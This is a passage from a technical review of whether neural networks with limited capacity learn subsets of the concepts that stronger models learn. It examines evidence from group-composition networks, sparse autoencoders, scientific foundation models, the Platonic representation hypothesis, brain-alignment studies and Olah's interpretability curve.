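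### Different selections, equal accuracy

These networks fit the subset claim well, since each uses frequencies from the same short list. But lack of ability cannot explain why they use different ones. Two networks that each picked four of the 29 frequencies at random would have none in common about 53% of the time, and both could still answer every question. Each has learned only part of the list because many selections work almost equally well for the task, and no amount of extra capacity would push either network toward the other's selection.

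More capable designs do not necessarily hold more of the frequencies either. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proves that the simplest kind of network, with one hidden layer, separates right answers from wrong ones by the widest possible margin when it uses every frequency, and it found every frequency in trained networks of this kind. But when McCracken and colleagues added layers, or let the network learn its own encoding of the numbers, it used only a handful of frequencies. They did not know why.

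Even networks with no frequency in common contain the same information. Because 59 is prime, each number has its own position on every circle, so rearranging the points on one circle can produce any other. As with the shuffled classifiers, whether the networks have different concepts depends on whether the arrangement of the information counts as part of a concept.

The theory also supports the discreteness claim, at least for these tasks. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks trained on every possible combination. Each neuron starts as a random mixture of all the irreps. They proved that, with probability one, training leaves it with a single irrep (or, for irreps with complex numbers, an irrep and its mirror image), so a continuous range of starting points leads to a short list of outcomes.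 When the order of combination doesn't matter, as in clock arithmetic, the irrep that starts out strongest in a neuron is the one that remains, and the others decay exponentially.

Each neuron also has a phase, the position on its circle where it responds most strongly. Phase still varies continuously, and the neurons' phases are spread evenly over all possible values. This only slightly weakens the claim, because neurons with different phases together describe the same circle. But someone who looked only at single neurons, and not at the circles, would find no discrete set.

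### Networks that are too narrow

All these networks had enough room for their task. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, came closer to testing limited capacity by training networks to combine a sequence of k elements. They proved that a two-layer network starting from tiny weights learns one irrep at a time. The next one it learns is whichever remaining irrep has the highest value of

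s^(k+1) / (C·d)^((k−1)/2),

where s is the irrep's strength in the way the inputs encode the group, d is the size of its matrices, and C is 1 if the irrep uses only real numbers and 2 otherwise.

If the irreps differ enough in strength, every network learns them in the same order, so one that stops early holds the first few that a finished network holds. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) likewise found that networks learning modular addition acquire the dominant frequencies first. But the usual encoding, which gives each element its own input, makes all irreps equally strong, so only the size of their matrices affects the order. For two elements, a 4-by-4 irrep scores only 12% higher than a 5-by-5 one, which helps explain why Chughtai and colleagues found no strict order. For five elements, the advantage is 56%. In clock arithmetic with an odd number of hours, no irrep has an advantage,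 so the order is random, as it was for equally strong modes in word embeddings.

Too little width has messier effects than too little training time. The networks Marchetti and colleagues studied need extra neurons to cancel unwanted by-products of the calculation. In their construction, adding two numbers exactly on a 59-hour clock takes 174 neurons, and adding five takes 2,784. Somewhat narrower networks still performed well by finding partial solutions, though their training was often unstable. Because these networks had too few neurons to cancel every by-product, they may hold imperfect versions of irreps as well as fewer of them. McCracken and colleagues found a related effect in clock arithmetic. In narrower networks, neurons that mainly tracked one frequency often carried traces of a second, and these traces faded as the networks grew wider. Limited capacity therefore seems to cause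 some blending, even where the complete solution has separate parts.

It is also hard to predict when a network is too narrow. Counting the neurons needed for every irrep suggests that larger groups require wider networks. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) includes a bound of this kind, which rises from 88 neurons for a group of 23 elements to 448 for a group of 113. But the width at which trained networks reached 90% accuracy on new examples fell from about 34 neurons to 27, probably because a larger group supplies more examples for each frequency. A defender of the hypothesis who attributes a missing concept to limited capacity therefore needs a measurement from networks trained on that task, because predictions based on counting concepts can be wrong even about the direction of the effect.

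### Dictionaries of different sizes

A sparse autoencoder is a learner whose capacity a researcher can set directly. It takes the activations x from a layer of another network and tries to rebuild them from a limited dictionary of features:

f = ReLU(Ax + b), x′ = Df + c.

Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D, which has length 1, is the pattern of activations that the feature stands for. Training adjusts A, b, D and c to minimise

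|x − x′|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises the total strength of the active features, which encourages the autoencoder to describe each input with only a few features. The researcher chooses how many features the dictionary has, so two dictionaries can be trained on the same activations with the same objective and differ only in size.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested what a larger dictionary adds by inserting its features into a smaller one. Some features improved the smaller dictionary's performance, so they carried information it lacked. Others worked much like its existing features and could replace them.

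The smaller dictionary lacked the new features, as the limited-learner explanation predicts. But Leask also trained another sparse autoencoder on the columns of the larger dictionary, and many of its features broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one. The larger dictionary was therefore not a list of basic units, and Leask suggested choosing a size to suit the task.

The sparsity penalty can produce such combinations by itself. Suppose objects come in three colours and three shapes, and the network under study represents each colour and shape with its own pattern of strength 1, all at right angles. In a dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, a red cube activates two features with a total strength of 2. In a dictionary with nine features, one for each pair of colour and shape, it activates only the "red cube" feature, with a strength of √2, or about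 1.41. Both dictionaries describe every object perfectly, but the larger one has a lower penalty and contains no feature for "red". One can compute each description from the other, but neither dictionary's features are a subset of the other's.

Two further distortions arise when features are related. Suppose a fifth of inputs show an animal, a quarter of the animals are dogs, and the network represents "animal" and "dog" with separate patterns of equal strength. A dictionary with room for one feature could store a pure "animal" pattern, with an average squared error of 0.05. Adding 0.30 of "dog" for each unit of "animal" lowers the error to 0.035. These figures leave out the constants b and c and the sparsity penalty. Interpretability researchers call this feature hedging. The narrow dictionary stores a blend of the two features, as the linear learner with room for one number did when gears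 that ran fast also ran hot.

A second feature removes the need for hedging, but the penalty creates a different problem. The dictionary can use one feature for "animal" and another for "dog", both active for dogs, with an average total strength of 0.25. It can reproduce the activations equally well with an average strength of 0.22, 12% less, if the "dog" feature includes the animal pattern and the "animal" feature is inactive for dogs. Researchers call this absorption. The larger dictionary then has features for "dog" and "animal other than a dog", so neither it nor the smaller dictionary has a feature that simply means "animal", although the network does.

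Hedging also tests Wentworth's one firm prediction about weak learners, that their abstractions should not form a continuum. If half the animals were dogs, the best single feature would contain 0.62 of "dog" instead of 0.30, and other proportions would give every value in between. Narrow dictionaries trained on different mixtures of animals would therefore form a continuum. A defender can fairly reply that the mixtures are different environments, and that dictionaries trained on the same mixture would still agree. But the subset claim fails even for a single mixture, because the narrow dictionary's feature is not one of the wider dictionary's features.

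Two networks' dictionaries can differ because of dictionary size or the sparsity penalty, so a researcher has to rule out both before attributing the difference to the networks.

### Fifty-nine models of matter

Scientific models provide a test outside toy problems, because researchers can check their predictions against physics calculations. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the 3D positions of atoms as input, others take protein sequences or chemical formulas written as strings, and a few are ordinary language models. The researchers gave the models up to 50,000 structures from each of several collections and recorded the last hidden layer. Their main similarity score resembles the one defined earlier but counts only pairs of structures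 that both models place among each other's 25 nearest neighbours.

The researchers measured competence separately, by how accurately a model predicts the energy of a structure. They first subtracted the part of the energy that depends only on how many atoms of each element are present, because the models had learned from two different conventions for calculating energy. On OMat24, a collection of inorganic materials, models with smaller errors had representations more like those of the most accurate model, UMA Medium.

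Shared training data probably explains some of this trend. Many of the models had trained on OMat24, which would make them both more accurate on it and more alike. The researchers found that, on these materials, two models of different designs trained on the same data were more similar than two of the same design trained on different data. But the trend also appeared within families of models that differed in size but shared a design and training data, such as one with versions from 31 to 154 million parameters. Accuracy also improved with size in these families, so separating the effects of size and accuracy would require comparing a large model and a small one with the same error.

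Two models with equal error on a single test may not be equally capable. MACE-OFF, which was trained on small organic molecules, predicted energies accurately on QM9, a set of small molecules, but its representations had little in common with those of other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it has settled into a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Orb V3, the model that others resembled most on QM9, did much better than MACE-OFF on a broader chemical benchmark. A defender of the hypothesis can reasonably say here that MACE-OFF is less capable, because the evidence comes from its predictions and not from its unusual representations.

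### Containing less or containing something else

Similarity scores are the same in both directions, so they cannot say whether a weak model holds part of what a strong one holds or something different. Information imbalance can help. To compare representation A with representation B, take each structure's nearest neighbour in A and find its rank in B, where rank 1 means that it is also the nearest neighbour there. With N structures, the imbalance is approximately

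Δ(A→B) = (2/N) × (average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A).

Δ(A→B) is close to 0 if A's neighbours are also close in B, and about 1 if they are scattered at random. A low Δ(A→B) with a high Δ(B→A) means A predicts B but B does not predict A, so A contains B.

The gears can show what to expect. Suppose 10,000 gears have log speeds and log temperatures that vary independently, by equal amounts and in bell curves. The approximate values are:

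| A tracks | B tracks | Δ(A→B) | Δ(B→A) | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and temperature | Speed | 0.015 | 0.56 | A contains B |
| Speed and temperature | Log speed plus log temperature | 0.015 | 0.56 | A contains B, a blend |
| Speed | Log speed plus log temperature | 0.77 | 0.77 | Partial overlap |
| Speed | Temperature | 1 | 1 | Nothing shared |

The measure can test whether one learner's representation contains another's, but not whether the weaker learner's concepts are a subset of the stronger one's. This is because it gives the same values for a learner with one of the two natural variables and a learner with a blend of both.

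If weak models held part of what strong ones hold, comparing them should give one low value and one high value. On familiar materials, Edamadaka and colleagues describe the pairs as spreading towards the corner of the plot where both values are high. Weak models had little in common even with one another, and the researchers conclude that each had settled into its own local optimum. This counts against the simplest version of the limited-learner explanation, in which a weak model is a strong one with some concepts missing.

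A more careful version of the claim is still possible, because a weak model can have the strong one's concepts even when both values are high. Suppose a weak learner tracks the speed of a gear perfectly but also tracks ten irrelevant quantities that vary just as much. Those quantities would largely determine which gears it represents as close together. The imbalance from the learner with speed and temperature to this one would be about 0.86, even though both track speed exactly. Weak models may therefore hold some shared concepts alongside many irrelevant ones, which can be checked by testing for particular concepts. But limited capacity alone does not explain the irrelevant ones, since a learner with little capacity would do better to leave them out.

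The models behaved very differently on unfamiliar structures. Most of the materials models had not trained on anything like OMol25, which includes large and complex molecules. Almost all of them predicted its energies poorly, yet both imbalance values were low for most pairs of models, meaning that the two models in each of those pairs held nearly the same information. The models now grouped more by design than by training data. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a collapse onto a representation that leaves out important chemistry.

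Despite the collapse, the representations had about ten independent dimensions on OMol25, roughly as many as on the familiar materials, so they had not become simpler in every way. The agreement depended on the scale of the comparison. The score based on 25 nearest neighbours was lower for the unfamiliar molecules, but a measure using the distances between all of them was higher. The models' representations seem to share the broad arrangement of these molecules but not the details.

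Weak models can therefore have similar representations because they have missed the same things. High similarity between two weak models isn't a sign that they have found natural abstractions, just as low similarity isn't a sign that none exist. On OMol25, only the errors in predicted energy showed that the models' similar representations were poor.

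## Does divergence shrink as models become larger and more capable?

If models diverge because of limited capacity, data or training, relaxing those limits should make their representations more similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) predicted this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and gave early evidence for it. They proposed that neural networks with different designs, training objectives and kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and a good enough learner should recover the reality that produced them.

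Huh and colleagues' argument from capacity assumes that one representation is best for the usual training objectives. A small network can compute only some functions, and these may not include the one needed for the best representation. Two small networks will then learn different substitutes. Larger networks are more likely to be able to compute the best representation, so they should converge on it. Huh and colleagues added that each further task rules out some representations. They also expected a tendency towards simple solutions to keep large networks from using their spare capacity for needlessly complicated ones.

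This argument predicts less than the subset claim does. It explains why weak networks should differ, but the substitutes they learn need not be parts of the best representation. A comparison of 78 vision models by Huh and colleagues fits the argument well. Models that did well across a range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the representations of models that did badly varied much more.

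### Pictures and captions

The best-known result compares models that take different kinds of input. Huh and colleagues collected pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, then gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they listed the k pictures that the vision model placed nearest to it. They did the same for its caption in the language model and counted how many items the two lists shared:

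s = (1/nk) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|.

Here n is the number of picture-caption pairs, and N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two models' lists for pair i. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists agreed with those of the vision models.

The score reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or real disagreement.

Such a score is hard to interpret. Suppose one learner tracks both speed and temperature for 1,024 of the gears compared earlier, while another tracks only speed, perfectly. With k = 10, their neighbour overlap is only about 0.13, because gears with almost the same speed usually have different temperatures. As with the earlier scores, a learner that tracks only the blend gets the same result. So a score of 0.16 is compatible with one model holding exactly half of what the other holds, but isn't evidence that it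 does.

Huh and colleagues did not expect models of images and models of text to agree perfectly, since no photograph conveys a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggested that agreement can rise only to a cap, which depends on how much information the two kinds of input share and on each model's capacity. This is the limited-learner explanation again, and it is hard to refute until someone estimates the cap. They also exempted narrow systems, since a program that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane.

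### Similarity by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common.

One cause is width, the number of values d in each representation. Suppose two networks, with widths d_A and d_B, respond to n inputs with independent noise. With thousands of values and only about a thousand inputs, many pairs of values will correlate by chance. Gröger and colleagues proved that the squared covariances between the two sets of values add up, on average, to d_A·d_B/(n − 1) instead of zero. Centred kernel alignment, defined earlier, therefore has a chance level that grows roughly as d/n.

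For noise that varies equally in every direction, the chance level of the similarity score is about d/(n + d), where n is the number of inputs and d is the number of activation values per input. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.11 for 128 values, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.80 for 4,096. Real activations are correlated with one another, so they behave as if they had fewer dimensions, and their chance level is lower. But wider models still tend to score higher, even when their representations are no more similar.

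Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01.

Greater depth can also raise the reported similarity by chance. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. The best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. If chance scores have a standard deviation of σ, taking the best of M layer pairs adds at most about σ√(2 ln M). This limit is 3.2σ for two 12-layer networks, which have 144 pairs, and 3.9σ for networks with 24 and 80 layers, which have 1,920 pairs.

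For neighbour overlap with 1,024 inputs, the standard deviation of chance scores, σ, is about 0.001 if the inputs behave independently. The best of 1,920 chance scores would then average at most about 0.014, less than a tenth of the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported, so chance does not explain their main result. It could still explain trends in kernel alignment, where the chance level is much higher.

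Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They keep one model's representations in order and randomly reassign the other's, so that each picture is paired with the wrong caption. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, search all the layer pairs again and record the best score. After a few hundred shuffles, they take a threshold τ that only 5% of chance results exceed. The calibrated score is

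s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.22, and a pair of large models scores 0.70 against a threshold of 0.65. The calibrated scores are 0.23 and 0.14, so the large models are less alike by this measure, despite their higher raw score.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 of the Wikipedia pictures. Calibration reduced the correlation between kernel alignment and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the plots no longer showed a steady rise with size. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, they and the vision models increasingly represented the same pictures as neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not become more similar.

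Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They regard it as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same distances between all inputs must also have the same neighbours for each input.

Comparisons between language models and video networks showed the same pattern. Neighbour overlap rose clearly with language model size only for the larger video networks. For a small video network, it stayed low however large the language model was. We would expect this if limited capacity kept the small network from learning concepts that the language model already represented.

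### Who is near whom, and how near

Neighbour overlap is a local score that ignores exact distances, while kernel alignment is a global score that depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences by adding a global score that ignores distances.

You et al. built a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points, from each model's representation. For n pictures, the tree has n − 1 links. Their score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs, with the same calibration, this share generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

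They then made both scores depend on distance. A shared link between pictures i and j counted in full only if both models gave it the same length, after rescaling. Otherwise it counted as

w = exp(−|log D_A(i,j) − log D_B(i,j)|/τ),

where D_A and D_B are the rescaled lengths and τ is now a tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, for 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and for almost nothing when τ is 0.01.

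The neighbour score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value at these three tolerances, and the tree score kept 83%, 35% and 6%. The neighbour figures are roughly what we would expect if the models disagreed about the distance between shared neighbours by 16% on average, with small disagreements more common than large ones. This is a moderate mismatch, and a strict enough tolerance would reduce any imperfect score. More importantly, the rise with model size also flattened as the tolerance became stricter. Larger models agreed more about which pictures belong together, but the increase in agreement about exact distances was much less clear.

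Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the tree score mostly repeats a local score with k = 1. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and in the models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The other shared links were more common than chance would produce, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that these links became more common as model size increased.

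Shi and colleagues also criticised the calibration that had removed the global trend. It sets the chance level for a whole network by the network's best chance match, which tends to come from layers with many effective dimensions, while the best real match may come from a different layer. Suppose the real match scores 0.5 in a layer where chance gives 0.1, but another layer reaches 0.4 by chance. Calibrating against 0.4 gives 0.17, while calibrating against the matching layer's own 0.1 gives 0.44. In one family of language models, calibrating the best score across layers changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of each network, the trend had the same direction before and after calibration.

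Agreement about close neighbours therefore grows with size in these models, but it is still unclear whether agreement about the overall arrangement does too. A mismatch in distances is a fairly mild problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because stretching a representation need not remove information from it.

### Newer models and better captions

Most of the language models in these comparisons date from 2023 or earlier. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that in more recent models, agreement with vision models levels off even as scores on reasoning tests improve. It also reports that neighbour overlap fell sharply when the collections of pictures were larger and the number of neighbours (k) stayed fixed.

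Some of that fall comes from how agreement is measured. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 pictures but the closest 0.001% of a million, so the models have to agree on much finer distinctions in the larger collection. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, the score stays fairly stable. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that image and text models agree on coarse categories almost as well as two models of the same kind do, but less well on how to rank items by similarity within a category. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" would produce this result, because it leaves out most of what makes two pictures of dogs on beaches look alike.

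In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether poor captions were hiding the trend. They compared 21 language models, including recent ones, with DINOv3, a strong vision model. On the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, the correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its agreement with DINOv3 was 0.46. On detailed captions that people wrote to describe each picture, it was 0.66, with or without calibration. Shortening those captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so whether captions describe the picture seems to matter more than how long they are.

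This supports the limited-learner explanation, because researchers could identify the missing resource in advance and supplying it had the predicted effect. Herbst and colleagues also roughly estimate the cap. With good captions, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models had a neighbour overlap above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models that take the same kind of input. Much of the gap between 0.16 and 1 would therefore exist even between two vision models.

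However, only some abilities predicted agreement between language and vision models. Agreement correlated at 0.73 with the language models' scores on a science test, but not significantly with their scores on school mathematics. Presumably, knowing what things are like helps a language model agree with a vision model more than skill at arithmetic does.

Size may also matter less than the training objective. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) trains text encoders to match different views of the same situation instead of predicting the next word. An encoder with 109 million parameters aligned better across vision and language than language models 660 times larger. Evidently, a small network can learn whatever this alignment score measures. If large language models lack it, the likely reason is that predicting words does too little to teach it. Wentworth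 does not accept different training pressures as an explanation for divergence once a learner is generally capable, so this kind of divergence is a bigger problem for his hypothesis than a shortage of parameters would be.

Even a very large training set can contain little data on particular concepts. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that representations of common words match more closely across language models than representations of rare words do. They attribute the weaker match for rare words to noise from having too few examples. This evidence is a correlation, and rare words may differ from common ones in other ways. Training two models on extra text that contains the rare words could test the explanation.

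Two models can also contain the same information but arrange it differently. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) compares representations both directly and after fitting a linear map from one to the other. In all five model families, the match after fitting improved faster with model size than the direct match did. This was still true when every representation had 256 dimensions, so the faster improvement was not just a result of larger models giving the map more dimensions to use.

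### Alike in failure

Comparing pictures with captions reveals little about how models use their representations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on problems with right and wrong answers. The study used 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, plus two with 70 and 72 billion to check the effect of size. The 800 problems came equally from four tests, covering school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations.

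Usama and Chang found that models' representations were more alike on problems most models got wrong than on problems most got right. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the models' limits caused divergence. The average kernel alignment between models was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models got right, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten got right. The figures were similar when the two largest models were included, at 0.901 and 0.839.

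Training made the models less alike. Their average similarity across all the problems fell from 0.864 with random weights to 0.612 after training.

Similarity also depended on the stage of processing. Usama and Chang divided each network at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They concluded that language models converge on how they encode a problem but not on how they work out an answer.

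All these figures come from uncalibrated kernel alignment, a kind of score that width inflates. With 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones, pure noise with 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.95 on either set, so a value of 0.897 is not good evidence of strong agreement by itself. But both comparisons used the same models, and having slightly fewer hard problems could raise the chance level for that set by at most about 0.03, which is less than half of the gap in scores between hard and easy problems.

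Both surprising results also hold under neighbour overlap, a more trustworthy measure. With k = 5, overlap was 0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones, while chance would give about 0.02 on both. It was 0.592 for untrained networks and 0.435 for trained ones, with a chance level below 0.01.

Calibration by shuffling removes the similarity that unrelated representations would have by chance. It would not remove the similarity between untrained networks that comes from sharing an input and a general design, because two similar pieces of text produce similar activations even in a network with random weights. Measuring how much networks have learned in common therefore also requires an untrained baseline.

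The result about hard problems is less general than the pooled figures suggest. Similarity was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 for science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but by only 0.007 for everyday situations. For mathematics it was lower, at 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The simple average of the four gaps is 0.02, so the pooled gap of 0.067 probably arises partly because hard and easy problems come from different tests. If a test has few hard problems, the similarity expected by chance would also be higher for those problems.

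The drop after the decision point is the hardest finding to interpret. When Usama and Chang grouped layers by depth instead, the similarity in deep layers was 0.917, so the figure of 0.274 seems to depend heavily on how they divided the networks. Later layers also prepare each model's particular output, and models can do this differently while sharing the underlying concepts.

Usama and Chang suggest that hard problems spread a model's attention thinly over the text, which reduces the differences between models. They explain the exception by noting that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, while science questions may allow more methods. They offered this explanation after seeing the results and note that it needs independent testing.

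These findings don't refute the limited-learner explanation, but they make it less informative. Limits can make models more alike as well as less alike, as with the materials models and unfamiliar molecules, so the explanation predicts nothing unless it states which effect to expect. A more useful prediction is that models become more alike, relative to a baseline of untrained networks, as they solve more of the same problems. The results for mathematics fit this prediction, but those for science and common misconceptions do not.

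At least some of the information shared by the models Usama and Chang studied has little effect on what those models do. A classifier trained to predict one model's mistakes from its activations could predict another model's with 66% accuracy, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed the relevant information, between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers changed.

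### Size and the brain

Neuroscientists have tested convergence by comparing language models with people. They usually record brain activity while someone reads or listens, then fit a linear regression that predicts the recording from a model's activations for the same text. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 such studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better, and the reviewers thought the evidence as a whole supported convergence.

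Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, pointed out that a larger model also gives the regression more values to use. In one of their experiments, each regression learned from about 308 sentences, while the largest models in their controlled comparison supplied 5,120 values per sentence. With so many more values than sentences, a regression can find useful predictors even in an untrained network.

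Lin and colleagues measured how well each network predicted reading times and brain scans, first with random weights and then after full training. On most of the five datasets, larger networks predicted better even without training. To control for this, the researchers subtracted each network's untrained score from its trained one. The benefit of training shrank significantly with size in 14 of 20 tests, which covered the five datasets at four depths within the network. On three of the datasets, it fell to zero.

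This removes much of the support for the claim that language models become more brain-like as they grow. It is weaker evidence that they become less brain-like, because larger trained models still made better predictions than smaller ones in most cases, and only their advantage over untrained networks shrank. An untrained network can already carry information about a word's position and the words around it, which leaves less for training to add. Lin and colleagues checked whether the larger models had reached the best possible score and concluded that they probably had not.

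Other controls have removed the trend without reversing it. One study cited by Lin and colleagues used the same number of units from every network and found that alignment did not change with size. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found no consistent gain between models of about 7 billion and about 14 billion parameters.

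The evidence from vision is more favourable. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reduced every vision model's representation to 300 dimensions before comparing it with brain scans of people looking at photographs, so differences in the number of predictors cannot explain the results. Models better at recognising objects still predicted brain activity better and were more similar to one another. In some higher visual areas, large models typically reached about 60% of the maximum score that noise in the scans would allow. The study did not subtract the score of an untrained network, so its control is less strict than the one for language.

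They also estimated how many independent directions separate a picture from its near neighbours in each representation. This number fell as models grew and trained on more data, and models with fewer such directions had representations more similar to one another's and to the brain's. This fits the earlier suggestion that weak models represent irrelevant details alongside the concepts they share with stronger ones.

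### Memory and shared abilities

Models with similar representations can have very different abilities. Starting from Usama and Chang's results, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* that shared ability depends on access structure, not on scale. Access structure means the ways a model can reach earlier text when it produces an answer. A transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A state-space model compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size.

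A state of fixed size can hold only a limited number of unrelated facts. To answer a question about any one of N facts of b bits each, a model needs about N·b bits of memory, so a million 10-bit facts require 10 million bits. A state of 64 numbers with 16 bits each has 1,024 bits, enough for only about 100 of those facts however well the model is trained.

Chen and colleagues found that representations became more alike with scale, but models' abilities still depended on how they could access the text. In a small experiment, a model with a 64-number state failed to retrieve the exact item 99.4% of the time. Adding one layer that could attend to the whole text reduced the error to zero, though Chen and colleagues note that this layer also added memory, so the two models did not have equal budgets. They proved the memory limit and measured the effect in small models, but they only conjecture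 that the whole field is moving towards designs with both kinds of memory.

A long list of unrelated facts is not a natural abstraction, and a good summary would leave most of it out. A state-space model that does worse than a transformer at recalling entries from such a list may still have every concept the transformer has. Its lower recall score gives no reason to expect different concepts, so a defender of the hypothesis shouldn't use that score to explain a difference in representations. To blame a missing concept on a model's weakness, a defender needs a test of an ability that depends on that concept.

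## What became of divergences that were blamed on weak models?

Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis have blamed several well-known mismatches between neural networks and people on the weakness of the networks. Some of these explanations are now old enough to check. The December 2021 summary of the hypothesis discussed three mismatches, all in networks that classify pictures:

- Some neurons respond to unrelated things. One responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs.
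- Networks seem to go by texture where people go by shape, so they take a cat with an elephant's skin for an elephant.
- A change too small for people to notice can make a network confidently give the wrong answer. Pictures altered in this way are called adversarial examples.

The summary placed all three in a "valley of confused abstractions".

### Olah's curve

The valley is the dip in a curve drawn by Chris Olah, who in 2019 led an OpenAI team that studied the inner workings of neural networks. Evan Hubinger described the curve in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) after long discussions with Olah, but warned that the account was his own interpretation.

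The curve shows how easily people can understand models of increasing strength. It starts high because people can read the coefficients of a simple model such as a linear regression. It then falls because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and rely on confused ones that only roughly match the real ones. The curve rises again as stronger models form crisper concepts, up to roughly human level. Beyond that, Olah expected it to fall again as concepts stay crisp but become alien. Hubinger suspected that this last decline reflects the limits of human inspectors, and that inspectors with enough help might not see it.

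*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* cites as evidence for the rise in interpretability that InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, was easier to interpret than AlexNet, a less accurate one from 2012.

The dip is a version of the limited-learner explanation, but it doesn't fit the subset claim well, because the learner has a confused version of the concept rather than lacking it.

The curve also doesn't specify how capable a model is at each turning point. If a model's concepts look strange, a defender can say that the model is too weak to have learned the right ones, or so strong that it has learned better ones. The curve yields predictions only if its turning points are fixed in advance, for example as scores on a particular test.

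The 2021 summary used one phrase for all three mismatches but attributed only the mixed neurons to a lack of capacity. It attributed texture bias to still pictures and network design, and adversarial examples to the training data.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The capacity explanation for mixed neurons is that pictures contain far more concepts than a network has neurons, so the network represents several concepts with one neuron. The summary suggested that larger networks, or other tricks, might separate them. If so, single neurons should become easier to understand as networks grow.

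*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most had trained on about a million pictures, but two had trained on 400 million. The researchers examined 767 units, most of them channels, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture. For each unit, paid participants saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least, then judged which of two new pictures activated it more.

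More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, and around 80% were correct for each of the nine networks, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Networks whose decisions were more like people's did not have clearer units either.

AlexNet was not among the nine, so Olah's comparison may well be right. But any improvement in single units seems to have stopped with GoogLeNet, and there has been a slight decline since then. Because nobody had said beforehand where the curve would peak, a defender could explain the decline by saying either that the newest networks are still in the valley or that they have passed the peak and are becoming alien.

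Superposition is a simpler explanation for the lack of improvement. If a larger network uses its extra neurons to store more rare features, it may have more concepts than a smaller one while each neuron remains just as mixed. This supports another reply in the 2021 summary, that single neurons may be the wrong thing to examine.

Dictionary learning follows from that reply. Sparse autoencoders, one form of it, can separate some features that share neurons, but Leask found that they have not produced a definitive list of separate concepts.

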